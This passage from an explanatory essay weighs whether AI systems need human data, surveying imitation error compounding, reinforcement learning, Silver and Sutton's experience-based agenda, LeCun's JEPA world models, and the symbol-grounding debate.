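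$$\epsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of the task's length. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001, it is 0.21 steps for a task of 20 steps and about 20 for a task of 200. If the imitator could recover after each mistake at once, the longer task would have only 0.2 spoiled steps.

More demonstrations help, but slowly. In the worst case that Wagenmaker and colleagues describe, the imitator's shortfall is roughly proportional to the square of the task's length divided by the number of demonstrations. A task twice as long needs about four times as many demonstrations to keep the shortfall the same. No method that learns only from demonstrations can do much better in that case, though many real tasks are easier.

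Yann LeCun's argument that a language model's errors accumulate rests on a simpler formula. If each token has an independent probability *e* of taking an answer irrecoverably away from the correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

With *e* at 0.001, this is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and 0.005 percent for 10,000. The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. Errors are not independent, since a model that misreads a question may get every later step wrong. A model can also sometimes recover from an error. If it has a 0.01 probability of correcting its mistake at each token after going wrong, then in the long run it is on course 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or 91 percent, of the time, however long the answer is.

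RL trains a model on situations that its own mistakes have produced, so the model gets practice at recovering from them. An attempt in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it still earns the full reward. Human-written solutions offer less of this practice because, as the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* notes, they often leave out the checking and reconsidering.

The same supplement compares R1 with GPT-4o, a model that does not reason at length, on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 61.8 percent using an average of 8,793 tokens, and GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent using 711. To fit LeCun's formula, R1's error rate per token would have to be about 36 times lower than GPT-4o's. More likely, R1 made many errors and repaired them, as it often does in its written reasoning. Majority voting helped the chess imitators, but 64 votes raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only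 from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. R1 still gets stuck in wrong lines of reasoning, though. Given 64 attempts at each AIME problem, it solved 90.0 percent at least once, about ten points more than it averaged with one attempt.

### Learning from consequences without a reward

Many tasks have no automatic score. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether every field was right. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2026, first released in October 2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether a language model could still learn from its own actions on such tasks. They started with expert demonstrations. At each step, the model proposed several alternatives to the expert's action, tried them and recorded what happened.

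The model learned from the records in two ways. In the first, it learned to predict the result of each action, such as the error message after an invalid date, before it trained on the expert's actions. In the second, it compared results and wrote an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. For a shopper with a $20 budget, it might explain that a red shirt matches the request but costs $30. It then trained on the explanation together with the expert's action.

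Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight environments, with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the 8-billion-parameter model completed 47.3 percent of tasks after imitation and about 58 percent after either new method. When trained with the new methods, it surpassed imitation on the full data using one eighth of the demonstrations. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, it needed half of the demonstrations.

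The results of the actions mattered, not just the extra text. When the model trained on explanations written without trying any alternatives, its WebShop score fell to 25.0 percent. However, the method needed many more interactions with the environment in exchange for fewer demonstrations, and the expert's action remained the target throughout. The experiment therefore shows that experience can reduce the amount of human data needed, but it doesn't show that experience can replace that data.

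The researchers then applied GRPO on three of the environments. Models that had started with early experience finished with the highest scores. Models that went straight to RL, without any demonstrations, did worst on all three and trained unstably. This supports the laboratories' practice of training on human data first and then by reward, at least for small models on these tasks.

### Whether practice on checkable tasks carries over

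This approach also needs skills learned on checkable tasks to carry over to other intellectual work. R1-Zero improved at mathematics but scored 46.6 percent on a test of following instructions, below the base model's 58.6 percent. The finished R1 scored 83.3 percent after further training on general examples and human preferences. R1 also beat DeepSeek's earlier chatbot on exam questions in law and history, which surprised its developers. But because of that broader training, it is hard to know how much of the gain came from practising mathematics and code.

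Patel thinks the question is open. He points to computer use, where progress has been slower than in coding although success is often easy to check. A developer can give a thousand coding agents identical copies of a program to repair, but can't send them all through the same checkout on Amazon. Building realistic copies of websites takes a lot of labour, though better coding models might soon do that work. Nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company a thousand times to learn which decision mattered.

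The optimists Patel describes accept that models need vastly more practice than people. They reply that developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of uses. They judge a model by how well it learns within a single session, which they say more RL has been improving. Patel sees a hint to the contrary in a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short texts may do worse when given long ones. If practice doesn't carry over from short texts to long ones, it may not carry over from office exercises to running a business either. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and it is weak evidence because handling longer texts is different from handling new kinds of task.

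## The case for learning from experience instead of human data

The large AI laboratories train their systems on human text and then add practice. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who invented several of the basic methods of reinforcement learning, expect systems to eventually learn mostly from practice, with human data playing a minor part. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), they predict that agents trained this way will surpass human ability in many fields.

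### Why human data might impose a ceiling

Silver and Sutton argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up or will soon use up most of the human data that can still improve a strong model. More human data would not be enough, because it can't include theorems that nobody has proved or materials that nobody has made. Expert judges can't fill this gap, because a model rewarded for convincing an expert that its plan is good can't discover a plan that the expert would underrate. Synthetic data from a fixed procedure help only for a while, since a model that keeps improving soon has nothing left to learn from them. Silver and Sutton conclude that the data must improve along with the learner, as happens in self-play. In the wider world, an agent gets such data by acting and observing what happens.

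Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a language a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then used reinforcement learning to generate 100 million more by interacting with the checker, about 1,000 for every human proof. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experience clearly contributed more than human data to this result, but the system still started from human proofs, and few fields have anything as reliable as a proof checker.

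Human judges limit a system to what they can recognise, which is usually more than they can produce, so the argument about judges is weaker than it seems. A mathematician, for example, can follow a proof she would never have found. The limit matters most when an idea's merit shows only in its results, since nobody can tell from a molecule's formula alone whether it will cure a disease. The claim that new knowledge lies outside human data also has exceptions. A new theorem may follow from axioms already in textbooks, so a system could in principle reach it by reasoning, but a new drug has to be tested in a trial. The argument for learning from experience is strongest for facts about the physical and social world that reasoning alone can't supply.

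### Four features of an agent that learns from experience

Today's chatbots mostly handle short episodes, and little carries over from one to the next. Silver and Sutton want an agent to have a single stream of experience lasting years, so it can adapt and pursue distant goals. An AI language tutor could follow a student for months and assign dull exercises whose benefit shows only in the final exam.

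The agent should also act on the world and observe it directly, instead of only exchanging text with a person. Models already run code and operate ordinary software. Silver and Sutton imagine agents that steer a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

Rewards should be grounded, but they can still come from people, such as someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. By this standard, a chatbot user who reports that a repair worked is supplying experience, even though the report is human text.

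The last feature is reasoning that isn't bound to human terms. Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for computation, and they worry about the assumptions that come with it. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in objects. Trained on thought from 1,000 years ago, it might have appealed to God; from 300 years ago, to Newton's mechanics; and from 50 years ago, to quantum mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing predictions against the world. Silver and Sutton say an agent that can't do this will only echo existing knowledge. They suggest that agents learn a model of the world, keep correcting it against what happens, and use it to plan.

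The history shows that experiments were necessary, but not that inherited ideas were a handicap, because the people who overturned each view had grown up with it. Newton built on Kepler's laws, which came from Brahe's records. A system that started from human text and then ran experiments would be working the same way.

Silver and Sutton say that RL without human data mastered many games and simulators but never extended to open-ended problems in the real world, and that training on human text provided the breadth it lacked. They think AI lost the ability to discover knowledge independently in the process, and they want to combine that ability with the breadth. They allow an agent to use a language model's computations while planning, and they expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning. This is close to what the laboratories say they are doing, though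 Sutton's own view is more radical.

### The Bitter Lesson

Researchers at the large laboratories often cite Sutton in support of their approach. In his two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which use ever cheaper computation eventually work best. He observed that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a system. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress levels off, and then a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes the system at a larger scale.

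In chess, the deep search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 outperformed methods built on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with hand-written knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and cylinders. Sutton concluded that developers should build agents that can discover as people do, rather than fill them with what people have already discovered.

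On one reading, language models are the best example yet of the argument in Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". Their developers don't write down rules of grammar or facts about the world. They apply one learning method to more and more data and computation, and the loss falls predictably. The essay gives this reading some support, because Sutton praises speech recognition systems that learned from "huge training sets", which were recordings of people talking, with transcripts that people had made.

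On the other reading, training on internet text puts human knowledge into a model through trillions of tokens, and it scales only until the text runs out. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, accepts much of this criticism in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He notes that people write the pretraining text, curate the examples for imitation and choose the mixture of RL environments. Patel adds, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, that developers use most of a model's computation to run it for users, and that the model learns nothing during that time.

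Sutton said in 2025 that language models may turn out to be a classic case of the bitter lesson, in which adding human knowledge keeps helping until a method that learns from experience overtakes it. He conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that in practice it always had been, and guessed that researchers become psychologically attached to it. His argument rests on past cases, most of which involved knowledge that researchers had coded by hand. Later in the same conversation, he called the lesson an observation about one 70-year period that needn't hold for the next.

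### Whether a language model has a goal

That conversation was Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview. Patel presented the AI labs' argument that imitation gives RL a useful prior, and Sutton rejected it. He said a prior is an initial belief about the truth, so there has to be a truth for it to be about. In RL the right action is the one that earns reward, so an agent can check its beliefs against the reward it gets. A model that predicts text has no such standard, because the only thing that makes a continuation right is that a person happened to write it.

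He also denied that predicting the next token is a goal, because the prediction doesn't change the world or affect which token comes next. He disputed that such a model has a world model, because it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and it doesn't change when events are unexpected.

Some of these claims are too strong. A base model trained on conversations learns to predict both sides, including how people respond to a remark, and one trained on logs of computer sessions learns to predict what a command will return. Such data records the consequences of actions, but other people chose those actions for their own reasons, so the data may not cover the situations that the model's own actions create. In their experiments on early experience, Zhang, Chen and colleagues addressed this gap by having language models try actions and learn to predict the results. Sutton's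 remark about surprise is accurate for a deployed model, whose parameters stay fixed, although the model can adapt within a session using its context.

Sutton's objection that language models lack goals fits pretraining better than the training that follows it. When Patel pointed out that models trained by RL had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that they had in some way been given the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics was different because it resembles planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. This is a narrower objection than saying that the models have no goal. The essay *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* accuses him of essentialism, meaning that he infers what language models can never do from what they supposedly lack, even when people point to models doing it.

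Patel's written reply was that imitation and RL are continuous. Predicting a token, he argued, is RL with episodes one token long. The mathematics supports him up to a point. Suppose that a model samples one token and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. If the model gives the true token probability *p*, its expected reward is *p*, and training moves the parameters in the direction

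$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \ln p$$

Ordinary pretraining moves the model's weights along $\nabla \ln p$, where *p* is the probability the model gives the true word. The RL update at that position has the same direction but is multiplied by *p*. If the true word has a probability of 0.001, RL learns from it a thousandth as fast, because the model has to sample the word by chance, while pretraining supplies it. The equivalence also leaves out the consequences of the model's actions, which Sutton cares about most. In pretraining, the next input is the next word of the text, whatever the model guessed.

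Patel argues, more practically, that the label doesn't matter if a model of what people say gives RL the start it needs. He borrows Sutskever's comparison of human data to fossil fuel, a finite resource that can still be the only way to reach the next source of energy. AlphaGo started from human games and was still superhuman, though AlphaZero was better. Patel infers that at sufficient scale human data stops helping much but doesn't necessarily do harm. He expects that a method that needs no human data will probably win eventually, and that researchers may well get there through language models.

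### What animals learn and what they inherit

Sutton cites animals as evidence that intelligence doesn't need imitation. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without being shown the correct muscle movements, and squirrels learn about their surroundings without going to school. He told Patel that psychologists find basic processes of prediction and of trial and error in animals, but none of imitation. He also said that researchers who understood a squirrel would almost understand human intelligence.

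Patel answered by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. To live in the Arctic, a person has to know how to find and kill a seal and prepare the meat safely. No individual could work out all the steps, so each generation copies its elders and perhaps improves a detail. Sutton accepted the account but called such learning a small thing on top of trial and error. They were partly asking different questions, since Sutton wanted to know what all intelligent animals share and Patel wanted to know why only humans have built semiconductors. Patel's question matters more here because superintelligence has to exceed what human science and industry can do, and people built both by accumulating knowledge.

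Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals don't learn as language models do in pretraining. An animal may watch another perform an action, but nothing makes its own muscles follow the correct sequence. But he objects that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of being born, which it couldn't do if it had to begin with random twitches and wait for rewards. Evolution has already provided most of that ability, and much of what looks like learning in a young animal is the brain maturing. Since developers can't rerun evolution, Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give billions of parameters a useful starting point. He describes the result as a ghost, a distillation of human documents, and thinks further training might make it more like an animal.

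In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask accepts Sutton's account of babies and animals but argues that if we discard the knowledge accumulated through nature and culture, relearning it would take an enormous amount of computation.

In his interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel raised a weakness in the comparison with evolution. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, by his figure, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution must therefore pass on something closer to a method of learning than a stock of knowledge. Karpathy conceded that the compression was remarkable, but replied that pretraining stores facts and also builds general procedures, such as the ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. He suspects that models rely too much on the facts and so do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of the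 knowledge and keep a "cognitive core". This puts him closer to Sutton than his defence of pretraining suggests, though the core he wants would still come from human text.

### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that an agent could develop its abilities by maximising reward instead of learning them from people. They hypothesised that the abilities researchers study separately, such as perception, memory, language and social intelligence, can all be understood as serving that goal. For example, a squirrel that gets as much food as possible has to recognise nuts, move through trees, remember where it has buried its stores, prepare for winter and cope with rivals. Its goal is simple, but the squirrel needs all these abilities because its environment makes the goal hard to achieve.

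Under the hypothesis, an agent that earned the maximum reward in a rich enough world would have to behave intelligently, which is easy to accept. Silver and his co-authors also suggest that an agent could learn such behaviour by trial and error, so a powerful enough RL agent could amount to AGI. Much depends on the environment, because maximising reward at noughts and crosses requires almost no intelligence, however good the learning method is.

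Later that year Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* that a single number represents conflicting aims poorly. A delivery robot, for example, might have three ways of working to choose from, each scored separately for speed and care.

| Way of working | Speed | Care | Equal-weight average | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
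| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Timid | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Most customers would prefer the balanced robot, but no weighted average ranks it first. With a weight *w* on speed, the reckless robot scores 10*w* and the timid one 10(1 − *w*), and one of these is always at least 5. If the reward is instead the lower of the two scores, the balanced robot wins. A single number can therefore express this preference, as long as the designer knows it in advance.

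The objection is stronger when the owner's priorities change. An agent trained on one fixed number may have to learn again when its owner starts to value speed more, whereas an agent that keeps separate estimates for speed and care could adjust at once. Vamplew and colleagues also consider separate aims safer, because an agent that maximises one number without limit may sacrifice whatever the number omits. Silver and Sutton (2025) partly answer the objection with a reward function that recombines signals from the world as the user's goals and satisfaction change.

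A single reward number also gives an agent little to learn from. Sutton answered in the interview that an agent learns from everything it senses, and he described four parts that do this: the policy, perception, a transition model (his name for a world model) and a value function. Perception builds a sense of the current situation. The transition model can learn from every observation, whether or not a reward comes with it. The value function predicts how much reward is still to come, which lets the agent learn long before the final outcome.

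The value function learns by temporal difference learning, a method Sutton developed in the 1980s. After each step the agent compares its earlier prediction with a newer one:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here *V(s)* is the predicted value of the old situation, *V(s′)* is the predicted value of the new one, *r* is any reward received in between, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose a chess program estimates a 50 percent chance of winning, captures a rook and then estimates 70 percent. With no reward yet and no discounting, $\delta$ is 0.20. The program immediately becomes more likely to make the capture in similar positions, and it slightly raises its estimate for the earlier position. Sutton thinks the founder of a company learns in the same way over ten years, because each step that makes success more likely acts as a reward. Karpathy doesn't find this convincing for such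 long projects. The method does depend on predictions that are already fairly good, and a first-time founder has seen no complete examples to learn them from.

None of this establishes how much experience an agent would need. *Reward is Enough* offers no guarantee about sample efficiency, and evolution, the best evidence that a simple objective can produce intelligence, took billions of years. Karpathy recalls that an early OpenAI project tried to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Rewards were too rare, and he now thinks such projects had to wait for language models. A simulator can speed up trials, but experience in the physical world can't be rushed. Silver and Sutton give drug trials as an example and see the delay as a possible safety benefit because it may slow AI's self-improvement, but it would also slow the learning their case depends on.

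It is also unclear whether learning from experience can produce broadly capable agents. Patel cited Toby Ord's observation that MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, had to be trained separately for each game. Sutton replied that its developers had never aimed for one agent that could play them all. He then said that no current method, including RL, reliably makes a network apply what it has learned in one situation to another, and that researchers get this result by adjusting their designs by hand. If he is right, an agent that learns only from experience has the same difficulty as a language model, and it can't draw on the enormous range of situations that human text covers.

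### What Silver and Sutton are building

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company aims to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. By April 2026 it had raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation without an established commercial product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, describes the method as RL with no pretraining and no human data.

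This is much stricter than the 2025 paper, and it raises two practical problems. First, an agent that has never seen human language can't follow instructions. It would have to learn what people want from the consequences of dealing with them, as a dog does, unless its developers added language later. Second, the agent needs an environment rich enough for general abilities to develop. If people build that environment, they decide what there is to discover in it. Patel makes the same complaint about the RL tasks that language models practise on, which he calls "human furnished playgrounds".

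Stanciuc (2026) reported in June, in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, that Ineffable would train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Kahn (2026) reported, in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, that in September the company hired six people with the title of cofounder. Investors and senior researchers evidently take the idea seriously, but their support doesn't show whether an agent can become generally capable without human data.

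Sutton is pursuing the idea with Khurram Javed at Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that learning and having a goal are both central to the mind, and recalls holding to this view in 2003, when AI was out of favour. His design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option, such as "walk to the door", is a way of acting and a rule for when to stop. Knowledge is the agent's predictions of what will happen if it follows an option.

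OaK starts with the four parts that Sutton described to Patel and adds a cycle in which the agent invents its own abstractions. Consider a robot whose reward is a clean kitchen:

1. It builds new features, or ways of describing its situation, out of those it already has. One might correspond to "the cupboard is open".
2. It picks out features that seem useful and sets itself the subproblem of bringing each one about, while still counting the ordinary rewards it gains or loses on the way.
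3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem, in this case a reliable way to open the cupboard.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect.
5. It plans with these models and uses the results to improve its policy and value function.

The robot keeps the features that turn out to help it plan and builds new ones from them, so opening a cupboard may become part of putting away the dishes. All of the agent's components keep learning throughout its life.

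Options make planning much easier. If a robot needs 1,000 small movements to do a chore and has five choices for each, there are 5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁹⁹, possible sequences. If it instead has five options that each take 100 movements, it makes only ten choices, and there are fewer than 10 million sequences. This partly answers the objection that trial and error is hopeless in a large world, but the robot must first find good options by trial and error.

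The cycle also depends on networks that can keep learning without forgetting. Sutton told Patel that training a network on something new often "catastrophically" interferes with what it learned before. Standard training avoids much of this by mixing all the data and stopping before deployment. OaK can do neither, so it needs a solution before its other parts can work at scale.

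## The case for senses, a body and learned models of the world

Like Sutton, Yann LeCun wants an agent that plans with a learned model of the world, but he expects it to learn that model mostly by watching. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) wrote that an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while machines still fall far short of human drivers after millions of simulated trials. He argued that the adolescent learns faster because she already knows how objects behave. She can predict what would happen if she took a bend too fast, so she doesn't have to skid off the road to learn to slow down.

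LeCun says infants acquire such knowledge in their first months, mostly by observation and with very little intervention, so his case is more about senses than about a body. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that a simulated one would do.

### Planning with a small role for reward

LeCun's proposed agent has a perception module that estimates the state of its surroundings, a world model that predicts how an action would change that state, and a cost module that rates how much "discomfort" each predicted state would cause the agent. The designers fix the basic sources of discomfort, such as a low battery, and the agent learns to predict future discomfort. The agent also has a short-term memory, an actor that proposes actions, and a configurator that adjusts the other modules for each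 task. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part because it has to break a task into subgoals and he doesn't specify how.

A robot of this kind might put a cup on a shelf as follows:

1. Perception turns the camera image into a description of where the cup, the shelf and the gripper are.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of movements.
3. The world model predicts the state after each movement.
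4. The cost module measures how far the predicted result is from a cup on the shelf.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower that cost.
6. The robot makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the process.

Control engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s. LeCun wants the machine to learn the model instead of having an engineer write it.

In RL, an agent usually has to try an action to find out what reward it brings. LeCun's agent has a formula for the cost, so it can calculate how to improve a plan before acting. He answers *Reward is Enough* in a passage headed "Reward is not enough". He argues that a single number carries little information about what went wrong, while every video frame gives a world model a great deal to predict. Prediction would therefore train most of the system's parameters, and reward would play "a relatively minor role".

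This separates LeCun from Silver and Sutton, although all three want a learned world model. Sutton's transition model also learns from every observation, but his agent has to act to discover which abstractions are useful. LeCun wants the agent to know as much as possible before it acts, because real trials are slow and can be dangerous. Transformer presents RL as one of two main bets in LeCun's vision, which doesn't match his own paper well.

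### Predicting a description instead of every pixel

LeCun's world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It learns from pairs of observations, *x* and *y*. In his example, *x* is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road and *y* is a video of the same car after the fork.

1. A neural network called an encoder turns *x* into a list of numbers, $s_x$. Another encoder turns *y* into $s_y$. After training, the lists might describe the car's position, direction and speed but leave out the trees beside the road.
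2. A predictor estimates $s_y$ from $s_x$. Since *x* doesn't show which way the car will turn, the predictor also receives a variable *z* for the missing information, here 0 for left and 1 for right.
3. The training program measures the distance *D* between the estimate and the actual $s_y$, using whichever value of *z* fits best:

$$F(x,y) = \min_z D\big(s_y, \text{Pred}(s_x, z)\big)$$

4. It then adjusts the encoders and the predictor to reduce this distance.

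Suppose the description is a single number, the car's final position in metres to the right of the fork, and *D* is the squared difference. The predictor gives −10 for a left turn (*z* = 0) and +10 for a right turn (*z* = 1). If the car ends up at −9.5, the error is 0.25 with *z* = 0 and 380.25 with *z* = 1, so the program uses the smaller error, 0.25. A predictor without *z* would have to give the same answer for both turns. If cars turned left and right equally often, its best guess would be 0, in the ditch between the two roads.

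Training can also fail through what LeCun calls collapse, where the encoders produce the same numbers for every video, making prediction perfect but useless. To prevent this, the training method must also push $s_x$ and $s_y$ to hold as much information as possible about their videos. It must limit the information in *z* too, because otherwise *z* could contain the answer.

A language model can list a probability for every possible next token, but no model can do the same for every possible image. Even a 100-by-100-pixel grey image with 256 shades has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸². LeCun told Fridman that his group at Meta had tried for ten years to learn about the world by predicting video. When a camera pans across a room, he said, nothing in the earlier frames reveals the texture of the carpet. A JEPA can leave the carpet out of its description and still predict that there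 will be a wall.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun compares this to choosing variables in science. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure to its temperature, volume and quantity, and leaves out the position and speed of each molecule.

His objection to predicting pixels has weakened, because video generators now produce convincing footage without calculating the probability of every possible frame. A diffusion model, for example, starts with noise and removes it in steps until one plausible video remains. But an agent reaching for a cup doesn't need to predict how the carpet will look, and generating that detail takes time. TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2 was up to 30 times faster than Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating world model, at controlling a robot arm.

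### What V-JEPA 2 learned from video

V-JEPA 2 (2025) is the best-known test of LeCun's proposal. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, Meta's researchers first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. They then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach a version of it how a robot arm's movements change the scene.

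The researchers connected this version to robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no data. It planned the arms' movements from a picture of the desired result, though it had received no reward and no training on those tasks. TuttoTech reports a success rate of 65 to 80 percent for picking up and placing unfamiliar objects.

The result supports LeCun's claim that a machine can learn much of what it needs by watching and only a little by acting. However, the tasks were short and took place in controlled laboratories. The model also relied on human data, since people had filmed most of the internet videos and had steered the robots by remote control in the 62 hours of recordings. LeCun's approach mainly replaces text with video, whereas Silver's company wants to avoid human data altogether.

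Longer tasks need plans at several levels of detail. In a 2022 paper, LeCun described making such plans as a largely unsolved problem and proposed a stack of JEPAs, called H-JEPA, to do it. In October 2026, LeCun, Wancong Zhang and three other researchers published a study of a stack whose levels predict the results of actions. According to TuttoTech, the top level predicts furthest ahead and plans towards the goal, and each of its predicted states becomes a subgoal for the level below. Sutton's options serve a similar purpose, but his agent discovers them while pursuing reward.

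LeCun now develops these ideas at Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. Fortune (2025) reported that he would be its executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun its chief executive. The company raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The Saudi newspaper Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reports that co-founder Michael Rabbat has since said the company is still doing research, and that it has given no product dates.

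### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun often supports his case by comparing the data that reach a child's eyes with the text that trains a language model. In the 2024 interview, he put the text at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second:

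$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 20{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

By this count, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the model. But the ratio depends heavily on both estimates. Others put the optic nerve's rate at only 1 to 10 megabits (0.125 to 1.25 megabytes) per second. Training sets have also grown. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July 2026 LeCun's figure for text was about 10¹⁴ bytes, or 400,000 years of reading.

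| Rate through the optic nerve | Bytes by age four | Compared with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text | Compared with 10¹⁴ bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes per second | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 58 times | 12 times |
| 10 megabits per second | 7.2 × 10¹³ | 3.6 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 megabit per second | 7.2 × 10¹² | 0.4 times | 0.07 times |

Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A camera filming an empty car park for four years records an enormous amount of data, but almost all of it repeats the previous frame, and text is less repetitive. Fridman raised this objection, suggesting that language is already compressed and might contain enough information to build a model of the physical world. LeCun replied that language only approximates what people perceive, and that people plan physical actions without words.

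That reply is better than the arithmetic because it concerns what text leaves out. People rarely write down what every reader already knows, such as how a full bag sags when someone picks it up by one handle. Repetition in video can also help a learner, because a model can predict one view of a turning cup from another only if it has learned something about the cup's shape.

People born blind complicate the comparison, because they receive none of these visual bytes yet reason about the world as well as anyone. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults what animals look like. The two groups largely agreed on shape, size and texture and differed most on colour. The researchers later found that blind adults may not know an object's usual colour but understand, much as sighted people do, why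 some kinds of object have a consistent colour. Intelligence evidently doesn't depend on a million billion bytes of vision. But blind people have touch, hearing and bodies that move, so they don't show that text alone would be enough.

### Whether words need a connection to things

Philosophers and cognitive scientists make a different argument for senses, which doesn't depend on the amount of data. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asked whether someone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more unknown symbols. Harnad concluded that some words must be connected to the ability to recognise things through the senses, and that other words can then be built from those. For example, a person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes".

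Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts answering in place of one of them. It does well at small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't work out a useful answer because it has never seen a bear or a stick. In their view, meaning connects language to something outside it, and a system trained only on the form of language can't learn that connection.

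Today's chatbots would answer the bear question sensibly, which shows that text can supply much more practical advice than the story suggests. This doesn't refute the argument, because their training text contains plenty about bears and sticks, while the octopus had seen only the islanders' messages.

One reply is that a large body of text contains the structure of the world as well as the patterns of language. If three unfamiliar towns are 30, 40 and 50 kilometres apart, they must form a right-angled triangle. The distances don't show which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image, but a few outside facts would settle both. Words might similarly get most of their meaning from their relations to other words, and need only a few connections to the world to anchor them.

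David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) that a being that had never had senses could still think, at least about mathematics or its own existence, although senses would greatly extend what it could think about. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish connection to the senses from reference, the relation between an internal state and the particular thing it is about. They argue that reference depends on the right causal history. A model's states could be about the world because the world shaped the text and training kept those states for tracking the world accurately. On this account, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

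Experiments have tested the claim about structure. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how text-trained models represent colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The two matched to a significant degree, though more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to Llama 2, a text-only model, and fitted a linear formula to its internal activity. The formula predicted the latitude and longitude of places it had not been fitted to. This method worked well for places across the world but much worse for places within New York City.

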